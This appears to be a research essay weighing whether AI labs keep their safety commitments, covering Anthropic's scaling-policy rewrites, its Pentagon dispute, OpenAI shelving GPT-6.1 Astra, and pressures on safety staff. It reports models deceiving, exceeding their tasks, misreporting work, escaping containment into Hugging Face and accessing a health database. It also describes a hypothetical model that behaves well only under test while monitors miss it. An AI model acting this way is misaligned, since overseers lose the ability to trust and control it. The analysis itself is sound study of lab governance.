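The Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test because Anthropic has published every version. There were nine between September 2023 and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards were stricter than ASL-2 and were meant for models that could, for instance, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

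| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a pause | September 2023: manage plans and finances so that the company can stop training if necessary | Absent from later versions |
| The next safety level | September 2023: define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model | Absent from October 2024 |
| Time between rounds of tests | Three months | Six months from October 2024 |
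| Insiders whom ASL-3 security need not stop | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | From May 2025, all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones |
| Safeguards that are not ready | Pause development and deployment | From February 2026, no unconditional promise to pause |

The longer interval between tests matters least. Anthropic had finished one round three days late, and it argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. The loss of the ASL-4 clause is more troubling, mainly because of how Anthropic handled it. Samin found no mention of it in Anthropic's announcements at the time. The company acknowledged it five months later, in the change log of the next version. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's published version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists four small ways the company had fallen short of its old policy, but doesn't mention the clause it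 had removed.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security promise about insiders, such as employees who try to steal a model's weights. The promise first applied about a week later, when the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic called the revision minor, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has collaborated with the company, thought it might significantly reduce the security required.

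Yet Anthropic did apply the rest of ASL-3 that month. It had built classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the policy forced the company to develop them, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. So an if-then commitment worked roughly as intended. But Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, and any lab has a commercial reason to avoid a bioweapons scandal involving its chatbot, so the case does little to show which of the two accounts is right.

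Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the promise that could have become very expensive. The company gave three reasons. First, its test results were no longer clear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, federal policy had shifted from regulation towards competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

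Anthropic now publishes one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and a more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, if AI could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, probably around the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to share policy recommendations with governments. The policy therefore states openly that Anthropic may train and sell such a model with weaker safeguards than it considers adequate for the industry.

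Anthropic justifies this policy with the "someone worse" argument that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it will follow the industry recommendations in some circumstances where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company was making commitments it could not go back on. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reads the rewrite as "a strategic announcement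 to show that they're open for business". She thinks Anthropic had never paid enough attention to the ordinary harms of current chatbots and was now giving up a pretence of safety that no longer served it.

Karnofsky is right that the rewrite broke no rule. Anthropic made the change openly and explained its reasons at length, which it had not done in October 2024. But for predicting what a lab will do, the case is much like a broken promise. Anthropic saw that keeping the promise might mean stopping while others continued, and withdrew it before it faced that choice. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, and the 2023 policy was valuable because it limited that freedom.

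Other parts of the policy have become stronger. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and the state of its safeguards, and in some circumstances an outside reviewer must examine it. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. Over three years the company has promised more disclosure but less about when it will stop, which would cost it much more than disclosure does.

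### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, while negotiating with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted a contract covering "all lawful uses". The Pentagon argued that laws and military policies already addressed Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

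AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) puts Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon at $200 million, only about 4% of the company's revenue that year. The punishment could have cost much more. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for businesses linked to opponents such as China. The label let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. A large manufacturer with both military and civilian customers might well decide that using Claude at all was too much trouble.

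Anthropic did not give way. It sued in two courts, because the government had applied the label under two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the wider ban and then, in August, ruled the label unlawful under the first law, which concerns the risk of an adversary sabotaging a military system. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

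The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two incidents helped to persuade the majority. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to worry about a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the government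 had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

As a result, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts, while the California injunction blocks the broader measures. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials backed the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and as of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

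The government's lawyer argued that Anthropic could not be trusted to stop at two restrictions, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that did not trust the company could simply stop buying from it. Some critics see Anthropic's refusal as a bid for power, since a supplier that can veto military uses has influence over the military.

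This case is the strongest evidence of the group against the commercial-incentive account. Two rivals accepted similar terms, so accepting was clearly the easier commercial choice. Anthropic may not have foreseen so harsh a response when it first refused, but it knew the consequences from March onwards and kept to its position for at least eight months. Its later conduct is therefore stronger evidence than its first refusal.

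This case warrants caution because the refusal may have improved Anthropic's standing with researchers and with customers who dislike surveillance, and the company's revenue grew several times over in the same period. The refusal does not yet meet the test suggested earlier, which requires a sacrifice of 5% of annual revenue, held for a year with no evident commercial return. The decision is evidence about Anthropic's leaders, but it does not show how much influence the safety staff had. It is also weak evidence about pausing, because Anthropic gave up one customer's business in 2026 but kept its place at the frontier, which a pause would have put at risk.

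### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The commitment was to an internal standard for how released models behave. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its task without checking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

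When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost a model designed to do more complex work with less help. Jain said the model had also become less inclined to give up when a task got hard. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers, an awkward time to report a failure. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed an upgrade by a month or two while customers went on using a model that was only weeks old.

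A purely commercial lab might have done the same. OpenAI intended the model for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, where a system that misreports its own work can seriously harm a customer. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face that summer, and that another had accessed an Australian health database. Altman had also just endorsed a slower pace for the industry. Another incident, caused by a model that had failed the company's own tests, would have been hard to explain to regulators or a jury.

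Labs under similar pressure have usually released the model and described its faults in the accompanying documents. Major developers rarely shelve a finished model on safety grounds, and Jain acknowledged that safety involves a trade-off. The decision is modest evidence that safety standards can stop a launch.

How strongly the September decision supports that view depends on whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard. If OpenAI fixed the behaviour and the new model passed the same tests, the company made a real but limited sacrifice to keep its standard. If it relaxed the standard, the decision only postponed the release of a model with similar faults. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the earlier version on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra did better.

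### Samin's case that Anthropic is untrustworthy

Samin's post, which predates the 2026 rewrite, questions a change in Anthropic's view of how hard alignment is, as well as its releases and scaling policy. In March 2023 the company wrote that it should act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Samin asks what happened in between to justify the change, and how the company would ever recognise that it was in the pessimistic case.

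Samin also examines Anthropic's lobbying. In 2024 the company sought nine changes to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. By his count, it got five in full and three in part, but did not formally support the bill. When New York considered a similar law in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned of large fines for smaller companies, although the bill applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing. Anthropic had also asked some departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. It began releasing people from these agreements after a critic made the practice public.

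Samin bases his argument on the pattern of Anthropic's changes of mind rather than on any one of them. If its leaders were simply learning as they went, he argues, some changes would have made the company more cautious and others less. Instead, he says, the changes consistently moved it towards the behaviour of an ordinary frontier lab. He therefore thinks that leaders always find a good reason for the convenient course, and that staff who hear those reasons one at a time will find each persuasive. He grants that other frontier labs are worse.

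One critic argued that people who run a company in a fast-changing field have to change their minds, and that a gap between an old statement and a new action does not show deceit. The same critic objected that "untrustworthy" is too vague to be useful because it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with other AI labs, companies in general, or some ideal. The critic said good criticism names a standard of conduct, shows why it is reasonable, and then shows that the company breached it. Another commenter found organised deception very implausible because Anthropic employs many of the sort of people who quit OpenAI in protest, and it would be hard to fool them all. This commenter thought biased judgement, self-serving explanations and ordinary carelessness were more likely. Samin replied that this was closer to his own view than the conspiracy that others had read into his post.

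The request for a standard is fair. If a lab that weakens a published commitment must announce it at the time, Anthropic failed in October 2024 and met the standard in February 2026. If a lab must never make a serious change to a promise shortly before the promise becomes inconvenient, Anthropic failed in both May 2025 and February 2026. The random-walk argument also needs correcting, because the company's promises to publish information and accept outside review have grown. The promises it weakened were mainly those that could have delayed a model.

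The leaders' honesty matters less to a researcher deciding whether to rely on a lab's promise than to someone judging the leaders as people. A leader who sincerely finds a new reason to break a promise whenever keeping it would hurt the lab is no more reliable than one who never meant to keep it.

### Comparing the cases

ASL-3, the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are ambiguous evidence of the labs' values because caution also served the companies' interests. Anthropic may have improved its reputation by refusing, and OpenAI avoided selling an unreliable product after a run of scandals. The broken and withdrawn promises are easier to interpret, since it is hard to see how values alone would explain giving a safety team too few chips. But they should not surprise anyone who already attributed the labs' behavior to commercial incentives, since that view strongly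 predicted them.

| Case | Cost of keeping the promise | What the lab did | Which account it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | Chips that other teams wanted | Gave the team far less, then disbanded it | Commercial-incentive, clearly |
| Anthropic's restraint at the frontier | Selling a weaker model than it had | Held back in 2022, led in 2024 | Commercial-incentive, weakly, as the promise is disputed |
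| Anthropic's promise to pause | Possibly stopping while rivals continued | Withdrew it openly before it came due | Commercial-incentive, moderately |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Pentagon work and the risk of a wider ban | Refused the terms and sued | Staff-values, moderately, though reputation may have gained and the leaders' own values may explain it |
| OpenAI's release standard for GPT-6.1 Astra | A delay of a month or two | Shelved the model and released a successor | Staff-values, weakly, as caution also protected sales |

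## How hiring, money and surroundings act on safety staff

Labs have weakened some of their promises although they employ many people who joined to make AI safer. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggests how this could happen while those people still care about safety. In its toy case, a company's ordinary ways of hiring, promoting and sharing information could together lead it to gamble with the world, even if every employee preferred the safer option and nobody planned the outcome.

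Only some of these mechanisms change what a person believes or wants. This distinction matters to researchers wondering whether their own values would last, and to outsiders trying to work out what has happened to a lab's staff.

### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose the true risk from a lab's work is 10%, but nobody can measure it directly. A thousand qualified candidates have estimates spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so their average is correct. If candidates join only when their own estimate is below 5%, the lab gets 250 people whose sincere estimates average 2.5%, a quarter of the true risk. This happens even though nobody has changed their mind and the lab may never have asked for their views. A visitor who surveyed the staff would find broad agreement and could easily mistake it for evidence that the risk is low, when it actually results from who chose to join.

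The filter would lower the company's average estimate even if it applied to only some of the staff. If half had joined for reasons unrelated to risk, their estimates would average 10% and the company's would average 6.25%, still well below the truth.

Departures can have the same effect. Suppose an alarming incident raises the estimate of each of the original 250 people by two percentage points, so that the estimates now run from 2% to 7% and average 4.5%. The 100 people above 5% resign, and the remaining 150 average 3.5%. The company's average has risen by only one point, even though each person's estimate rose by two.

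leogao, an OpenAI researcher who replied to the essay in its comments, thinks selective hiring is "very real". Many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI, leogao writes, and those who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. By leogao's guess, the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't regard extinction as a serious prospect, and probably most don't really take artificial general intelligence seriously either.

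Another commenter found this insane, given what the heads of the labs say in public, and asked whether some taboo stopped colleagues from discussing it. leogao replied that a taboo isn't needed to explain it. The average Amazon employee has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones, and people at OpenAI also care about their pay, their colleagues and their families. A further reply objected that OpenAI used to employ people with strong views about the stakes and that many of them left, so today's indifference may be a result of their leaving. leogao is one person guessing about one company, but also disputes other parts of the essay, so the comment doesn't come from someone who accepts its whole argument.

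At a lab known for caution, the filter may act on a different belief. Some people probably apply to Anthropic because they are frightened, but they will join only if they think it reduces the danger. Suppose the company has no effect on the risk, and candidates' estimates of its effect are spread evenly from a 10-point increase to a 10-point reduction. If only those who expect a reduction of at least 5 points join, the staff will believe on average that the company lowers the risk by 7.5 points, even if they are as worried as its critics.

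When a lab grows quickly, whom it hires matters more than what happens to its existing staff. leogao says OpenAI has roughly doubled every year. At that rate, even if nobody leaves, half the staff have been there for less than a year and three-quarters for less than two. Newcomers bring habits from Google or Amazon and group with others from the same company, which divides the culture. Anthropic had roughly 940 workers at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, so at most 18% of the later workforce was there at the end of 2024. If those 940 people all stayed and put the risk at 20%, while the newcomers averaged 5%, the company's average would have fallen to under 8% in 21 months.

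Some evidence suggests that people sort themselves between labs. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported in 2025 on research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. This could be because safety-minded people move to the lab they trust more, but it could also be because engineers of all kinds move to a fashionable start-up, which SignalFire thinks is part of the reason.

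Separating selection from value drift would require asking the same questions of applicants, people who decline offers and new recruits, then asking those recruits again two years later. Selection creates a gap before recruits start work, while drift appears later as a change within the same people. One commenter's suggested questions for insiders included whether interviewers bring up catastrophic risk, whether being outspoken helps or hurts a candidate, and what sort of people stay for more than two years. A reply warned that a criterion as vague as "culture fit" can conceal a filter, but also that the theory becomes untestable if people answer every negative result by proposing a more indirect mechanism.

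Selection can also cause real changes of mind. Suppose a researcher estimates the risk at 10% but joins the first lab anyway, where colleagues' estimates average 2.5%. The colleagues seem clever and well informed, so the researcher weights their average equally with the original estimate and moves to 6.25%. This is usually a sensible way to treat disagreement, but here it leads the researcher away from the truth because the people who would have answered 15% never took the job.

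### Why people who object may stay quiet

Suppose a release needs the work of ten engineers, all of whom would rather delay it, and the company replaces anyone who refuses. Each engineer would give up $5 million to stop the release, and refusing would cost each one $500,000 in pay and shares. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it has a better than 10% chance of stopping the release. An engineer acting alone might put the chance at 1% and so comply. If all ten refused together, the chance might be 90%, and each would gladly take part. Without some way to agree to refuse together, all ten help with a release they all oppose.

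The essay points out that replacing people hurts the company too. It loses time, and the replacement is probably less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired them first. The essay therefore advises people not to go along with things they oppose, though it accepts that coordination is hard.

OpenAI rarely dismisses people for caring about extinction risk, according to leogao. The one arguable case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, dismissed in 2024, but leogao calls the circumstances complicated and thinks others had acted on similar beliefs to much the same extent without losing their jobs. Most worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. This counts against the simplest version of the essay's mechanism, in which the company fires dissenters. It counts less against the fear itself, since employees can lose resources and influence while keeping their jobs.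 The number of dismissals is also a poor measure because, if all staff expect punishment and so avoid dissent, the company has no dissenters to dismiss.

Better evidence would come from comparing anonymous answers with signed answers to the same question. A large gap would suggest fear. Another measure would be how many people who had openly opposed an important decision were still on the same team two years later.

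Staff at a frontier lab can coordinate quickly, as OpenAI's employees did in the campaign to restore Altman. But their equity gave most of them a financial reason to want him back. Refusing to work on a profitable release would require them to coordinate against their financial interest.

### What each team knows

The essay also imagines a danger that someone can recognise only by knowing three facts. Suppose a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the company's monitoring software misses the bad behaviour, and a planned product will let the model act on customers' systems without review. The risk of disaster is 10% if all three are true and zero otherwise. Three teams each know one of the facts and give each of the other two a 30% chance of being true. Each team puts the risk at 0.3 × 0.3 × 10%, or 0.9%. People who would refuse to accept a 10% risk might accept 0.9%, even though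 they all reasoned correctly from what they knew.

leogao doubts that compartmentalisation explains much at OpenAI, "at least not yet". The company has not often restricted information in this way, and leogao doubts that more information would have made many people worried who were not worried already. The essay's deliberate version, in which managers keep teams apart, therefore has little support from the one insider who addressed it.

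Information can become divided by accident, though. leogao says that teams in a growing company stop talking to each other by default, and that preventing this takes more and more effort. Even when teams do talk, changing what they are doing often requires a lot of work from senior people. This probably affects safety staff more than most, because judging the risk of a whole system requires findings from many teams.

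One could test for the problem by giving each team the other teams' findings and seeing whether its members' estimates jumped. It would also help to know whether risk assessors soften their conclusions when they write to colleagues outside the team, and how long they usually stay in the job. According to the essay, a company could even tolerate a team that knew everything, provided the team was isolated and short-lived. Nobody would need to plan that either, since a small budget might be enough to make people leave. OpenAI's Superalignment team partly fits this description, since it was short-lived but hardly isolated.

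### Which safety work gets support

leogao reports that OpenAI gives promotions and resources to people whose work is obviously useful to the company. An alignment project gets "a huge boost" if its supporters can argue that it will improve a model's abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a product that millions of people use. Abstract work is hard to do if it has no clear link to products or to the company's accepted research plan. leogao thinks these incentives strongly shape what people choose to study and probably explain why so much work described as alignment concerns the current model instead of future systems far more capable than people.

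leogao finds much of this reasonable. A company that gave resources to everything would waste them, and safety researchers are in some ways lucky that industry funds any speculative work at all. Current models are also a sensible place to try out safety methods. So a lab that funds product-related alignment work may be making a good scientific judgement, and an outsider would struggle to tell.

Small differences in support add up. A safety department might have ten people working on problems in current products and ten on problems that more powerful models could cause. If the first group grows by 50% a year and the second stays the same size, after three years about 34 of the 44 staff will work on current products. The company can truthfully report that its safety department has more than doubled, and it will not have cut anyone's budget or told anyone to change subject.

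A researcher could move from safety work to product work through a series of reasonable requests, such as a month helping with a launch and then a quarter on a tool that customers want. Each task might help with safety, and the researcher gradually starts asking whether the work might help instead of whether it is the most useful thing they could do. This change could be detected by comparing what people planned to study when they joined with what they were doing two years later, and by checking whether the lab promoted them for product-related work ahead of equally good work of other kinds. This evidence would not show that their values had changed, because someone can spend three years reducing a chatbot's errors and still hold all the beliefs they arrived with.

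### What equity does to judgement

Safety researchers have to decide whether a borderline test result is worrying enough to justify a delay, and a financial interest can influence that decision without their noticing. They face such decisions more often than a clear choice between money and preventing a catastrophe, which is rare.

Anthropic's employees held shares and options worth about $232 billion at the offer price in its flotation, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to International Business Times. Holdings vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, used a model to estimate that about 5,100 people, or 96% of the staff, hold more than $1 million, and about 600 hold more than $100 million. It estimates that at least 2,800 hold more than $10 million, so the median employee has somewhat more than that. Another firm, Sacra, also used a model and estimates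 that only about 2,800 current and former employees have $1 million or more, but it used a lower valuation and counted only vested equity.

An employee with $10 million in shares who thinks a three-month delay would cut the share price by 5% would expect to lose $500,000 on paper. That is about three years' salary, excluding equity, for an administrative job that Anthropic advertised in 2024.

Equity also discourages people from leaving. At the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. They would generally have to stay to collect the other $46 billion, which averages nearly $9 million per employee. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few employees had left and that they understood what they could be giving up, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires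 on Paper*. Dario Amodei has a different explanation for Anthropic's low turnover. In 2025 he said that rivals offering huge pay packages were trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he said money cannot buy. Low turnover is consistent with both explanations. Equity doesn't keep everyone, though. Jacob Coxon gave some up when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

Once staff can sell, the effect may weaken or reverse. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell back up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. After the flotation, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Someone who sells the maximum will still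 have more than half their holding tied to the share price. But a person with several million dollars in the bank has less to lose by annoying a manager or resigning. leogao thinks that many senior people at OpenAI no longer work mainly for money, and that very able people who do care mostly about money leave after a few years to retire or start a company.

The timing of objections and resignations could indicate how much equity matters. If equity keeps people quiet, both should become more common just after shares vest or a sale window opens. Open objections from people who stay would be better evidence than resignations, because some people who resign will simply be retiring.

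Giving the money away removes less of the conflict than one might hope. Anthropic matches employees' donations with its own shares. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. People hired later can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one.

Suppose an early employee has 100,000 vested shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, and pledges half of them to charity. The company adds 150,000, so charities are due to receive 200,000 shares worth $16.6 million, and the employee keeps $4.15 million. If the price falls by 10% before the charities can sell, the employee loses $415,000 and the charities lose $1.66 million. An employee who cares only about their own money has a moderate reason to oppose a delay, but one who also cares about the charities has a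 much stronger reason, and it feels like a moral one. Because employees' Class E votes are based on pledged shares, the staff with the most votes also tend to have the most charitable money that depends on the share price.

People outside Anthropic have a similar interest in its value. The founders' charitable pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for donations from founders and staff, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who fund AI safety work as well as other causes, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but causes they care about may still gain when the company's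 value rises. When a safety researcher asks friends who work in charity for an independent opinion, some of those friends may be hoping for a grant.

Yoshua Bengio was asked about Anthropic's newly rich staff in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He urged them to look honestly at their work and its consequences, and said that even safety staff contribute to the danger in some ways. Equity gives staff a financial reason to avoid that conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took precautions against such pressures when he joined Anthropic, which suggests that some staff see the problem.

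### What research outside AI adds

Since the mid-twentieth century, sociologists have studied a similar problem among scientists who learn one set of values at university and then take jobs in industry. William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry* (1962) argued that these values would clash with those of industry, because science rewards contributions to knowledge, open communication and long projects, while companies want profits, secrecy and quick results. Kornhauser allowed that some scientists would adapt, but thought some conflict was unavoidable.

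Merrick (1975), in *Young Scientists and Their Work*, tested this idea on 357 final-year British doctoral students in physics and chemistry, then interviewed 40 of those who went into industry, about a year after they started work. They accepted commercial aims and reported no conflict of values, because they had not been attached to the ideals of pure science that theorists attributed to them. The earlier questionnaires showed that this was already true at university, including among the students who stayed in academia, so industry had not changed their values.

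Other studies that Merrick reviews did find people adjusting. Barry Barnes interviewed 281 final-year science undergraduates and later spoke again to 55 who had taken industrial jobs. Almost all of the 55 cared about publishing only as much as their employer expected, including some who had stressed its importance as students. But they resisted managers who overruled them on technical questions without knowing enough to justify it. Simon Marcson found that the laboratory at a large electronics firm and its recruits both adapted, but that the recruits changed more. Steven Box and Stephen Cotgrove studied ten chemical and pharmaceutical companies and found that employers' choices and scientists' own choices tended to filter out the scientists most committed to open science.

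Merrick's result applies well to the many lab employees who, as leogao describes them, never had strong views about extinction. It applies less well to safety staff, who often choose the job because of a specific fear. They are more like the committed scientists in Box and Cotgrove's study, who were less likely to enter industry and more dissatisfied when they did. Barnes's finding should worry safety staff more, since people who had said they valued something stopped pressing for it when their employer didn't reward it. But giving up journal articles is a much smaller concession than giving up on preventing a catastrophe, and none of these scientists stood to make millions.

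*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) estimated how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, using 166 job offers made to 66 biologists, each of whom had at least two. The best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which can hide the tradeoff when offers to different people are compared. Across the whole sample, pay had almost no connection with permission to publish, but within each person's offers, jobs that allowed publication paid about 25% less. At the average salary offered, a little over $60,000, the difference is about $15,000 a year.

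So employers could attract scientists for less money by letting them do what they valued, which gives some support to the staff-values account. But the estimate is fragile. More than 90% of the jobs allowed publication, so it depends on perhaps a dozen offers that didn't, and the result was weaker when Stern left out academic jobs. The sums were also far smaller than the equity at a frontier lab, and a person's willingness to give up $15,000 a year for a principle is weak evidence that they would give up $9 million.

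*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the compensation they would want for giving up publishing varies greatly, and that some would give it up for nothing. Scientists who valued publishing mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less than those who valued it for advancing knowledge. If safety researchers vary as much, a lab that wanted to keep its staff quiet could hire people who would ask for little instead of paying the most committed to stay silent. Those hires might have publications as good as the most committed researchers' and say much the same things in interviews.

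Medical research provides the best evidence that money can influence findings as well as careers. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their methods were no worse by the usual measures, so the difference may come from choices those measures miss, such as what to compare the product with and which results to publish.

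This applies fairly directly to labs that test their own models, because their staff choose the tests, decide when to stop testing, and write up the results. The pressure may be stronger on lab staff, who own shares in the company whose product they are testing. On the other hand, some safety researchers build their reputations by finding faults in models, an incentive that a drug company's trial staff generally lack. The review compared studies, not people, so we cannot tell from it whether anybody's values changed.

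Direct evidence on value drift is thin. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie reported on 38 acquaintances from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that has supplied many people to AI safety. Over about five years, roughly half had become less committed. This was an informal list of one person's contacts, and someone can leave a movement without abandoning its aims. The count is still a useful reminder that many idealistic people in their twenties become less committed wherever they work. If a third of a lab's safety staff lost their original purpose within five years, that alone would not show that the lab had caused it.

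## What safety staff can change from inside

A researcher can keep their values through years at a lab without changing anything it does. To have influence, they need something that the company wants and would lose by ignoring them.

### Where employees' power comes from

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, judged that Google would barely react if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but that ten senior people, or even one, might change its mind. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Jeff Dean's departure would have been a disaster for the company. Dean spent 27 years at Google, became its chief scientist and helped lead work on Gemini, its main family of AI models. Few safety researchers have that much leverage, because a lab can usually finish its next model without them.

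Safety staff control some work that executives cannot easily check. They choose what a test measures and explain unexpected results to executives. A chief executive can overrule them, but that would mean going against a written finding that might later come out in court.

Labs also need to look responsible to the people they want to hire. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi (thezvi) quotes Dario Amodei on how Anthropic uses this. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. If Amodei is right, people have some of their influence before they accept a job, when they have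 no unvested shares to lose.

Safety staff's power inside a lab depends on the lab needing people. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI takes over more of the research as well, threatening to resign will give staff less influence.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of these choices. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. Leaders listen more to someone who might leave, but an easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most tend to leave first. Hirschman also described officials who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed in government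 as known dissenters, whose colleagues could predict their objections and so discount them.

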